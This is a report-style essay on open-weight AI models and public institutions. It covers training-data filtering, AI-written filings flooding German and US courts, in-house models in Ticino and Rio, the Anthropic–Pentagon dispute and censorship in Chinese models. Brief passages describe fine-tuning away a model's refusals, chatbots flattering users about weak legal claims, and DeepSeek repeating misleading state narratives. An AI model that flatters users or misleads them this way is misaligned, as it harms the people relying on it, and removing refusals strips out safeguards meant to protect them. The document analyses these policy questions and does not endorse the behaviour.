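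Developers of open models can leave dangerous material out of the training data, a defence that doesn't rely on refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered in this way. The filtering didn't harm the models' other abilities, and its effect withstood much more hostile fine-tuning than earlier safeguards had. But a filtered model could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in the request. Developers can't apply this defence to weights that are already public, and it's uncertain how well it would work in a much larger model that can infer the missing facts.

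### Why disease is different

Software defenders can quickly put published work to use. When a company learns of a flaw in its browser, it writes one fix and sends it to hundreds of millions of computers, often within days. Defenders can also test their own systems by attacking them, and finding a flaw takes most of the skill needed to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the case for publishing is weaker where no such quick fix exists.

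Disease is the obvious example. In January 2020, researchers published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But a vaccine also needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Britain was the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine, on 2 December, and by then about 1.5 million people had died. AI might shorten the design stage, but that was already the shortest stage. In the model above, the share of fixes installed stays at zero for months, during which the formula reduces to 100 × p and better tools only add to the danger.

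Some power stations and water works run control software that operators can't easily update without shutting down the plant, and old government systems may have no supplier left to write a fix. An open model that is good at finding flaws could help people attack these systems for years.

Defenders also have an advantage against biological attacks that they lack against hacking. A hacker can copy a program and try again the same evening, but a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which are slow to acquire and can attract attention. Governments can require companies that make DNA to order to check what they are making and for whom, and that check works whichever AI model the customer used.

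## Can ordinary users overwhelm courts and public offices?

Ordinary, lawful use can also strain an institution. Anyone may appeal against a benefit decision, ask a ministry for its files or comment on a draft plan, and an official usually has to read what they send. Public offices can manage this partly because most people never write. A convincing appeal takes time and some legal knowledge, but AI now saves much of the time and supplies much of the knowledge for almost nothing. If institutions weaken as such tasks become easier and cheaper, the effect should show up here early. Courts in Germany and the United States publish enough figures to look for it, but these rarely establish whether AI caused a change.

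### The cost of filing

In the simplest model, a person files a claim when

chance of success × payoff > cost of filing

Suppose a German woman believes that her job centre, the office that pays basic income support, owes her €500. She has a 10% chance of winning, so her expected gain is €50. If writing the claim takes a day that she values at €80, she doesn't file. If a chatbot drafts it and the cost falls to €5, she files, although her case is no stronger.

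If drafting a claim costs €80, a €500 claim is worth filing only if the chance of success is above 16%. If drafting costs €5, the threshold falls to 1%. Cheaper drafting therefore brings in more weak claims, but also more strong claims for small amounts. Someone with a 90% chance of recovering €60 has an expected recovery of €54, which makes filing worthwhile at €5 but not at €80.

A court's capacity doesn't grow with the number of filings. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 950, so it keeps up. If filings rise about 16%, to 1,100, the court falls behind by 100 cases a month, and after a year 1,200 are waiting. Even if it then hires enough staff to decide 1,150 a month, it needs two years to clear the backlog. Longer filings can also create a backlog. If they add 10% to the work of each case, the same court can decide only about 909 a month, fewer than the original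 950 filings.

### A search for flooding in 12 countries

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for real cases of "flooding", which they define as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service that AI causes and that strains the service. (This is Lewis Hammond, not Samuel Hammond, who wrote *AI and Leviathan*.) Similar surges have happened without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

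The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax, courts and public consultations. For each combination, a Google model with web access listed services that might be affected, which gave 2,288 candidates. Models then gathered and reviewed evidence on nearly all of them, and a human checked the results. A service entered the dataset only if it met three conditions:

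- There was a plausible and specific way for AI to make requests cheaper, such as drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
- A government body or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 candidates passed, about one in 27. They came from 11 of the countries.

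| Feature | Cases | Share of the 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Government officials attributed the surge to AI | 58 | 69% |
| Only outside sources did so | 26 | 31% |
| Requests became longer or more complex | 76 | 90% |
| Requests became more numerous | 50 | 60% |
| Both | 42 | 50% |

In 87% of cases, the cause was people using a chatbot to write something and then submitting it themselves. The researchers found no clear sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own. Most users acted in good faith, but some Brazilians submitted AI-generated medical certificates to get disability benefits, and a few organised campaigns filed information requests or challenges to voter registrations in bulk.

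Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these surges, and they don't estimate how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require officials and journalists in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. But the search included only services for which somebody had blamed AI, which weakens this argument. If officials wrongly blamed AI at 4% of the candidate services, the search would have found about as many cases as it did. An overloaded office also has a motive to blame chatbots instead of its own decisions or staffing. On the other hand, the dataset probably misses many real cases, because officials can't recognise a chatbot's style in a short online form the way a judge can in a long letter.

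The strain was mostly moderate. The more serious cases were objections to property tax valuations in the Netherlands, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and lawsuits in the German social courts. In all of them, a successful request is worth money or obliges officials to do a lot of work, and the number of requests had stayed down mainly because the procedure was difficult. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect courts and tax offices to be most exposed in the near term. A firm limit, such as one tax return per person per year, reduces the danger. They base these risk factors mostly on theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested how well the factors predict floods of requests.

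### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts review benefit authorities' decisions, for example over a wheelchair or parental allowance. Claimants can easily bring a case because they rarely face costs and don't need a lawyer, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). Specialist lawyers are scarce, so many people have only a chatbot to help them. A Bundestag paper counts about 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law.

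A survey by a German judges' journal found that ordinary cases rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent cases by 47%, according to Walsroder Zeitung. In an urgent case, someone asks for a quick provisional order, perhaps because they can't pay the rent. Judges deal with these first, so an increase delays other cases. The Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2026) reported that filings in Berlin rose by 15.6%, about as much as in the example above, to their highest level in six years. In neighbouring Brandenburg, they rose by about 9%.

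The growth sped up in 2026. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) cites figures from two welfare groups and a lawyers' association on disputes with job centres. From January to July, formal objections rose 31% from a year earlier, lawsuits about 19% and urgent court cases 125%. Urgent cases rose in all 16 federal states and more than doubled in 12. In September, ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) reported a doubling at one northern court and linked it to AI-written applications.

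The dataset of 84 cases includes letters of more than 4,000 pages, and complaints in Saxony run to up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). Judges can't skip the irrelevant parts. The judges' association NRV (2026) points out that courts have to examine AI-written arguments carefully, including the parts that a chatbot made up. In August the president of the Federal Social Court, Christine Fuchsloch, warned that the increase in urgent cases could block the justice system. Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, quotes a complaint about AI-written submissions "that lead to nothing".

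It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused, because nobody counts AI-written filings and claimants rarely label them. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) says its estimates rest on judges' experience. The court's judges believe AI helped write a considerable part of the submissions in basic-income cases, especially where the claimant had no lawyer.

There are rival explanations too. The seven courts of the Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) received almost 20% more cases in 2025. It points to the weak economy and the rising cost of living, and expects welfare reforms to bring more cases. The welfare groups blame harsher decisions by job centres. A stricter basic-income law took effect on 1 July 2026, too late to explain most of an increase measured from January to July, but job centres may have become stricter before then.

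If AI mainly drew in hopeless claims, claimants should be winning less often. In Saxony, they won at least partly in 24.42% of the urgent cases that judges decided in 2025, compared with 26.05% the year before, according to Medienservice Sachsen. With 905 decisions, the drop amounts to about 15 cases, and the rate had moved by ten percentage points between 2021 and 2022. These figures therefore give little support to the idea that the new claims are much worse. They don't rule out AI as a cause of the increase, since it could also have helped people with good claims. Comparing the growth in cases with and without lawyers would be more informative, because harsher decisions by public offices should increase both.

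Courts can sometimes free up time for extra cases by ending duplicate work, but they can make that saving only once. When the social court in Duisburg introduced electronic files in September 2023, its staff had to keep every file twice. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) describes the double filing as time-consuming and reports that it ended in March 2025.

One person can also burden a court without a general rise in filings. *Mein Justizpostfach* (beck-aktuell, 2026) reports on a man who sent more than 180,000 pages through the justice system's online mailbox until a Berlin administrative court stopped him. The headline figure was 800 pages a day. Scanning and copying can produce that much without AI, but AI makes it possible even for someone with no documents to copy.

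Companies also add to the courts' workload. In June 2026 Germany's state justice ministers complained that specialised law firms were still straining the civil courts with standardised mass claims. According to the Justizministerkonferenz's *Sachgerechte Rechtsanwaltsvergütung in zivilgerichtlichen Massenverfahren* (2026), the firms already use AI to produce some of the documents.

### Information requests and public comments

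Freedom of information laws let people ask for government records, usually without giving a reason. The Australian government, citing a wave of AI-generated requests, has considered bringing back the fees it abolished in 2010. A bill from September 2025 would also have banned anonymous requests and let agencies refuse any request that needed more than 40 hours of work. Opposition politicians called the changes undemocratic. A fee of a few dozen dollars might stop an automated campaign, but it would also burden a local journalist who sends twenty requests to find one useful document.

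Schmitz and colleagues class the Australian case as an increase in the number of requests, not in their length. They say in one passage that the government considered the fees, but in another they list reintroduced fees among responses that appear effective. Since nobody has paid these fees, the Australian case is better evidence of how governments react to flooding than of what stops it.

In Japan, a consultation on the Strategic Energy Plan, which sets out how the country intends to get its energy, was flooded with comments that became longer as well as more numerous. The authorities blocked some submissions by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and dismissed responses in batches. Blocking an address is quick and doesn't require judging what a comment says. But a whole university or office may share one address, and a campaigner can switch to another in seconds.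 Batch treatment is easier to defend because a consultation isn't a vote, so a thousand copies of the same argument need only one answer.

Governments were receiving overwhelming numbers of submissions before language models existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software. Ordinary mass campaigns are a burden too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air, in which the agency took three years to change one number and had to process 700,000 comments. Language models probably wrote few of those comments, because the comment period closed in March 2023.

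AI makes public comments to agencies harder to sort. Software can easily group identical letters, but if a model rewrites each letter in a different voice and adds an invented personal story, an official has to read far more of them to see that they make the same point. An agency that ignores a serious objection may lose in court, so it can't safely discard them all.

### Americans who sue without a lawyer

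The best data come from the US federal courts. For about two decades, people who represent themselves, known as pro se litigants, appeared in roughly 11% of federal civil cases, not counting cases brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. The pro se share was still 11.4% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly flat.

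Several details fit AI as a cause. Nearly all the growth came from people who chose to sue, while the number who had to defend themselves without a lawyer fell slightly. In all but six states, the 2025 figure was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a local rule change can't explain it. The growth was also concentrated in areas where many people already went without a lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure, with almost none in fields like patents.

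Shah and Levy explain this last pattern with a fuller version of the filing model, in which a person can hire a lawyer, file alone or do nothing. AI reduces the effort of filing alone, which matters most when the main task is writing a clear account of what happened and least when the case needs experts and months of argument. The number of cases with lawyers didn't fall, so most of the new pro se litigants probably wouldn't otherwise have sued. But some people may have switched from hiring a lawyer to filing alone, because growth in other cases with lawyers could hide the change.

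Shah and Levy measured the work involved using 46 million docket entries, the records of each motion, response, order and hearing. They counted only the first 180 days of each case, because many recent cases are still open and comparing finished cases would have made the recent ones look misleadingly short. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases were producing 158% more early entries per court than before AI. There were more cases, and the average number of entries per case had risen from 16.9 to 23.3. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, so the lawyers are probably using AI too.

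Despite this, cases took no longer to finish. Judges and clerks may be working harder or spending less time on each filing, and the records can't show which. The courts can't easily expand, because only Congress can add federal judgeships.

Shah and Levy also ran a random sample of 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and under-represents pro se ones, so the 18% figure does not measure the share of pro se litigants who use AI.

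*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found nearly the same increase in about 2.8 million filings. The share of cases brought by pro se plaintiffs averaged 11.33% before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. The share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about 3 points a year afterward, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The increase remained after controlling for the district, the type of case and the pandemic.

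Cohen-Sasson then examined 12,842 pro se complaints in civil rights cases and a broad group of other cases under federal statutes. The test for AI combined three features: sentences of similar length, words typical of chatbots, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase since then. That increase was 13.9% of the complaints that people wrote freely instead of on a court form. The next table compares the flagged complaints with the others from the same period.

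| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, where a judgment favoured one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The outcome rows cover only finished cases, and the last row is weak evidence because 6.4% is just three wins out of 47. The difference in dismissals is more solid. A chatbot can add citations to a complaint, but a judge wants specific facts that make the claim plausible, and the plaintiff has to supply those. Easier drafting may also have brought in weaker claims, as the filing model predicts. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so some people may greatly overestimate their chance of winning.

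The two studies' findings about quality could both be right, even though Shah and Levy found that the mix of outcomes hardly changed. If 13.9% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which would be hard to see in the totals.

Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Everyone in the country got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy neglected other causes. One is growing household debt, since people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers, but that would mostly add defendants, and the growth was in plaintiffs. The paper's political explanation is better. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped consumer-protection cases and lost most of its civil rights lawyers, which may have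 left people to sue for themselves. But the share had already risen by three percentage points in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before Trump returned to office.

Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which often wrongly flag people who write in a second language. The detector used here wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence against that concern, though it may still miss lightly edited AI text. AI likely caused a good part of the increase, but nobody can yet say how much.

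### What people gain

Many of the extra cases that add to judges' work are justified. Sell reports that about a third of the lawsuits against job centres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction. In 51% of successful objections, the decisive reason was the office's errors or omissions. If the effort of writing had stopped those people, the job centres' backlogs would have been shorter partly because mistakes went uncorrected.

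In American federal courts, the number of pro se cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900. Plaintiffs usually get something from a settlement, though it may be small. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes Amr Abouelmagd, who used ChatGPT to help write his filings in an international custody dispute. Neither he nor his ex-wife had a lawyer, and in December 2025 he won an order from a Supreme Court justice.

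Cohen-Sasson calls the typical gain "access to drafting", which is less than access to a remedy. But if more people file and the chance of winning stays the same, more people win. Some people also value a hearing whatever the result. The gain doesn't seem to go mainly to the poorest. The share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release, and plaintiffs with AI-flagged complaints were not significantly more likely to have a waiver.

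### Fees, limits and other responses

Governments had responded in 56% of the 84 cases, often only with guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues recorded the stronger measures listed below, and one case can involve several.

| Response | Cases | Examples | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making requests harder | 14 (17%) | Fees, blocked internet addresses | People with little money, time or technical skill |
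| Redesigning the service | 13 (15%) | A Korean service for checking whether case numbers are real | People whose problem doesn't fit the new form |
| Using AI to process requests | 21 (25%) | Sorting comments in Britain, spotting fake medical certificates in Brazil | People whose request the software misreads |

A fee is the quickest of these options. Saxony's justice minister has raised the idea for lawsuits in Germany's social courts, and in November the state justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", taz reported.

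Suppose the court in the filing model charges a €60 fee. The woman with a 10% chance of €500 now faces a total cost of €65 for an expected gain of €50, so she doesn't file. Neither does the person with a 90% chance of €60, who has the better case. If the court refunds the fee to everyone who wins, only the stronger case is worth filing. That person loses the fee one time in ten, so it costs €6 on average, while the woman with the weak case can expect to lose €54. A refundable fee is therefore much fairer in theory. In practice, someone who is suing because they have no money for food can't advance €60, and the fee doesn't deter a weak claim if a chatbot has convinced the claimant that it is strong.

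Unlike fees, page limits deal with long filings. They can hurt a person with a complicated illness and twenty years of records, although a chatbot could help that person shorten the account. Limits on the number of requests per person depend on identity checks. Those checks work well against one person who pretends to be thousands, but not against thousands of real people who each file once. They also exclude people without the right documents or a smartphone. Requiring everyone to appear in person would stop most automation, but it would be very hard on people who are disabled, live far away or can't leave work.

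Governments can also make claiming less worthwhile by cutting the benefit or narrowing who qualifies. This works regardless of what AI can do, but it takes money from people who didn't cause the surge. The Netherlands took a narrower approach to companies that filed objections to property valuations on owners' behalf. It stopped them from collecting fees on certain objections, which removed their reason to file but still let owners object.

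Redesigning procedures harms fewer people than other responses do. The German judges' association NRV proposes a simple digital route into the social courts that helps people file. A good form could ask for the decision, the date and the disputed amount, so a judge would no longer need to search 40 pages for them. Some benefits need no application if the state already knows who qualifies. But large reforms can take years, and all 13 redesigns in the dataset were small.

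Courts and public offices could also use AI to read AI-written submissions. Germany's justice ministers endorse this for mass claims. The Justizministerkonferenz's *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (2026) says AI can organise the files and set the parties' arguments side by side. American judges have less freedom, since interim guidance bars them from drafting opinions with AI. The law in many countries also limits automated decisions, with good reason, because a summary that omits the one relevant fact in a 200-page letter could cause someone to lose their home.

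Schmitz and colleagues expect these measures to prevent collapse. They worry that an office will respond to a surge with whatever it can introduce fastest, usually a new barrier, and so take away the access that AI had given people.

### Does open release make flooding worse?

Almost none of this requires a published model. Free chatbots from several companies can write an appeal or a complaint, and the American studies detect AI text without identifying which model produced it. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of complaints flagged as AI-written rose closely with the number of weekly ChatGPT users. This is consistent with most people using closed chatbots but doesn't prove it, because general interest in AI was rising over the same months.

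A government could ask the company behind a closed chatbot to limit how many legal filings the chatbot drafts per account, to mark its text so that courts can recognise it, or to warn users when a claim looks weak. Nobody can impose such a rule on a downloaded model. A laptop can run a small model that writes a passable letter to a job centre, but small models contain less knowledge than large ones, so they may produce more made-up law for courts to check.

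The loss of this control probably matters little for ordinary users. A cap per account would hardly affect large numbers of people who each file one claim, and most plaintiffs with AI-flagged complaints had not appeared in the sample before. A ban on all legal help would reduce the number of claims, but it would also stop people from using their legal rights. Warnings about weak claims seem more useful, and most people would see them because they will keep using whichever chatbot is convenient.

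Open release does give organised campaigns an advantage. The provider of a closed chatbot can notice one customer asking for 50,000 versions of the same objection and close the account, but no provider can do this if the campaign runs an open model on its own server. The dataset contains few cases of such deliberate bulk filing.

Open release could matter more once agents can handle the whole process, from finding a benefit to filling in the forms and chasing a reply. The best agents now cost money, and Schmitz and colleagues note that price or restricted access could reduce flooding or confine it to wealthier users. Open models weaken these barriers by making capable agents cheaper and harder to restrict, which would also let poorer people use them. A public office would then have to rely on its own rules, such as a limit of one objection per verified person per decision, which works the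 same way whichever model wrote the objection.

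## What do public institutions gain from open models?

Letters to a benefits office often contain medical records or details of someone's debts. If the office uses a closed AI model to sort them, they go to a company's servers, but an office that holds a model's weights can keep the letters in its own building. It can also test and retrain the model, keep using one version for years, and carry on if a supplier or a foreign government withdraws its service. However, the office takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do.

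### Translating confidential documents in Ticino

Ticino is one of two Swiss cantons with Italian as an official language, so its administration translates a lot of documents, many of them confidential. Employees may use online tools such as DeepL, but sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes the replacement, a model that runs in the canton's own data centre, so employees don't have to anonymise documents.

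The model is a version of Apertus, which two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre launched in September 2025. A local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller of the two original versions, which has 8 billion parameters, on increasingly well-chosen translation examples, ending with human translations. In the company's own tests, the model's score rose from 90% to 94%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 92% and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4%, though Artificialy had not fine-tuned either for translation. This suggests that a small model is good enough for a narrow task. About 100 employees were to try the tool first. EPFL's account doesn't include the cost.

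Ticino's previous tool used a model from Mistral, which publishes weights but not its full training data. Apertus comes with both, and a canton official gave this as an important reason for switching. Most other open models offer less to inspect. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, but an office can run thousands of tests on it without showing a supplier the questions.

Apertus is much weaker at other work. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes an Artificialy manager's estimate that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Some of that gap comes from openness, because developers who publish their training data and respect copyright have less text to use. One of the project's leaders says in the July announcement from CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, that Apertus isn't meant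 to compete with frontier models. The Swissinfo article also reports four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments outside the project.

The digital agency Liip tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about Zurich. The July update gave more useful answers than the original, but commercial models were still better at keeping every statement faithful to the sources. Liip had not yet used Apertus in any client project.

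Brazil's federal institute for applied economics, Ipea, has an internal chatbot on the server it uses for confidential data. It has also built tools to search legislation and turn scanned documents into text. Its list of open models includes some from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Z.ai, so it can change models without moving the data.

### Keeping the same version

ZüriCityGPT runs on a closed model. According to Liip's *Apertus 1.5*, it used one small OpenAI model for most of July 2026 and switched to a newer one on 31 July. Such a switch hardly matters for a search tool, but it could matter for an office that uses a model to help decide claims. If two versions give different answers on 2% of 50,000 claims, the result for 1,000 people depends on when the office processed their forms.

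A public office that holds a model's weights can choose when to change versions. If someone appeals a decision, the office can run the original letter through the same version again. To do this, it also has to keep the exact instructions, settings and software, because models usually choose their words partly at random. This consistency is useful in a formal institution, but a fixed version also repeats its mistakes, so the office still has to check whether the decisions are right. It also has to supply the text of any relevant law passed after the model was trained.

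An office with its own copy of an open model could also keep working through a cut-off like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of research and an expert workshop, finds that foreign governments reacted mainly to the American "kill switch" and much less to the danger the model might pose.

### The work that comes with the weights

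The leading closed providers sell their models with servers, safety filters and help with legal compliance. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the European think tank CFG, points out that open weights come with none of this, so adopters have to build these services or buy them separately. CFG reports that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy, and a town council can't easily match the salary a bank would offer them.

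Suppose, using invented figures, that an office runs a large model on a server that costs €300,000 and lasts five years. Electricity and maintenance cost €40,000 a year, and two engineers cost €100,000 a year each, which brings the total to €300,000 a year. If a hosting company charges €2 per million tokens, the office breaks even at 150 billion tokens a year, or 30 million documents of 5,000 tokens each. Few public bodies process that much. Several could share a server, and a small model like Ticino's needs far less hardware. But most offices that want a large model won't save money by running it themselves, so their reason for doing so has to be privacy or control.

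The office also has to secure the server, install software updates, control who can use the model and test it after every change. The tests need to cover the search software as well as the model. In Liip's experience, one wrong answer about Zurich's population arose partly because the search software had picked an outdated source.

Open weights make it easier to hire a different contractor to retrain a model. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written before 2025, compares models to military hardware. When the US Army bought a new assault aircraft, it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder hadn't met the Army's requirements for technical data that would let other companies maintain the aircraft. A closed developer is similarly unlikely to give its weights to a rival for retraining. With an open model, several contractors can compete for the job.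 CSIS presents this as a preliminary argument and doesn't measure any savings.

### Rio de Janeiro's borrowed model

In April 2026, Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026) presented Rio 3 Open, a family of six free models. City Hall promised that users could process all their data locally and that the city could develop AI "without depending on foreign platforms". The models came from Alibaba's Qwen, which the head of IplanRio, the city's technology company, said his staff had modified. A developer's blog post, AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), lists planned uses including watching security cameras for suspicious activity, analysing accountability documents and answering citizens' questions, and cites a reported cost of 500,000 reais, roughly $100,000.

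In June the city published a much larger model, Rio 3.5 Open, with 397 billion parameters. It credited Qwen as the base. Within days the Shanghai laboratory Nex-AGI announced that most of the model was its own Nex-N2-Pro, a version of Qwen with extra training for agent work. Anyone with the weights can check such a claim. If someone blends two models by averaging, each weight in the result lies the same fraction of the way between the two originals:

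Rio = α × Nex + (1 − α) × Qwen

Nex-AGI reported values of α between about 0.57 and 0.59 in four parts of the model. Such a regular pattern would be very unlikely if the city had trained the model itself. Nex-AGI also removed the built-in instruction identifying the model as Rio and asked it 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none.

IplanRio confirmed the blend to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo, explaining that blending gave strong results with little computing power (Gonçalves, 2026, *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*). IplanRio blamed the missing credit on human error and said it had uploaded a test file instead of the final model, which had gone through further training. The model's page carries an apology and a promise to upload the right file (prefeitura-rio, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*). Both licences allowed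 the city to use the models, so the complaint was about credit.

The page also shows about 190,000 downloads in a month, but that doesn't mean any city office uses the model. According to the blog, public statements conflict on whether public money paid for the model.

The case shows that a city can obtain a large model cheaply, but that little of the model may be the city's own work. In the blogger's programming test, Nex-N2-Pro scored 83 out of 100 and the original Qwen scored 42, so much of the published Rio model's ability probably came from Nex-AGI's training.

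### When a supplier sets conditions

The US government's dispute with Anthropic raises a different problem, because the supplier was willing to sell but not for every purpose. The Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to this, with two exceptions, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes the exceptions as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

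In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic refused, he might either invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security or declare it a supply chain risk. These judgements are nearly opposite, which suggests that the threats were meant to win the argument over terms.

The government chose the second option. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. Mayer Brown (2026) reported in March that several agencies, including civilian ones, had immediately begun dropping the products.

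Two courts then reached different results. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

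If the Pentagon ran a model on its own machines, it would not have to worry about a supplier altering the model after delivery. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues more generally for open weights, because a government that holds the weights doesn't depend on a vendor's policies, finances or staff security clearances. If the model refuses a task, the government can fine-tune the refusal away.

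Open models still lag far behind closed ones on long, unfamiliar tasks, so a military that gives up closed models may get worse work. Grogan's further claim that open models had already matched closed ones therefore makes the choice look too easy. But an open alternative helps even a government that prefers a closed model, because the government can more credibly threaten to reject the supplier's terms.

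Open models strengthen the state, and there is a good democratic argument for that. Voters didn't choose Anthropic's managers, and a company that can veto military operations has a power that normally belongs to elected officials. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to the Maryland radio station WFMD.

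But a supplier's conditions can also restrain a government where the law is vague or out of date. A government's promise to act lawfully depends on who interprets the law, and in secret programmes its own lawyers usually interpret it first. A supplier may notice unusual use, and its employees may object in public. Mass surveillance once needed thousands of people to listen and read, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. AI reduces the number of people involved, and a government with its own copy of the weights doesn't need the supplier's cooperation.

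Anthropic's exceptions were a weak check in any case, since the Pentagon could look for a supplier that would accept its terms. Courts, legislatures and auditors can still require an agency to log what it does with a model. The supplier of a closed model may keep logs too, but an agency that runs its own copy of a model makes the only record. The lack of a second record hardly matters for translation in Ticino, but it matters a great deal for a security service, and in a country without independent courts there may be no other check on that service.

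### How sovereign is a state with someone else's model?

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to run and govern the AI it depends on without permission from another state or a company. Stanford FSI finds that few governments expect to build everything themselves. They mostly want enough choice to act in their own interests, so they combine access to foreign models with some domestic capacity. It also finds that many announced projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

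Governments had not built mainly on Chinese models by the start of 2026, although most of the strongest open models come from China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of a Center for a New American Security index, covers government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 50 language-model projects it covers, 23 were known to build on an existing open model, and some used several. Meta's Llama appeared 14 times, Mistral's models seven times, Google's Gemma six times and China's Qwen five times.

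Use of Qwen was growing, however. Only one of the projects had used it before 2025, but one new project adopted it in each quarter of that year. Meta has since described its new Muse Spark model as unsuitable for open release in its current form, which may push more governments towards Chinese models. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has signalled that it may also publish less.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that adopters depend less on the weights they have than on the next release. The Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese laboratories' most advanced models. Such controls couldn't disable a ministry's existing copy, but that copy would fall behind as other models improved. An old model can stay useful for translation for years, but it may be little help against attackers with newer ones. The ministry could switch to an American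 or European open model, such as Amazon's Ergo, if it can afford to.

### Censorship and hidden faults in Chinese models

A model's weights can also reflect political choices. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama each refused fewer than 3%. Misleading answers are harder to notice than refusals. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. A school that uses such a model to prepare history lessons might not spot them.

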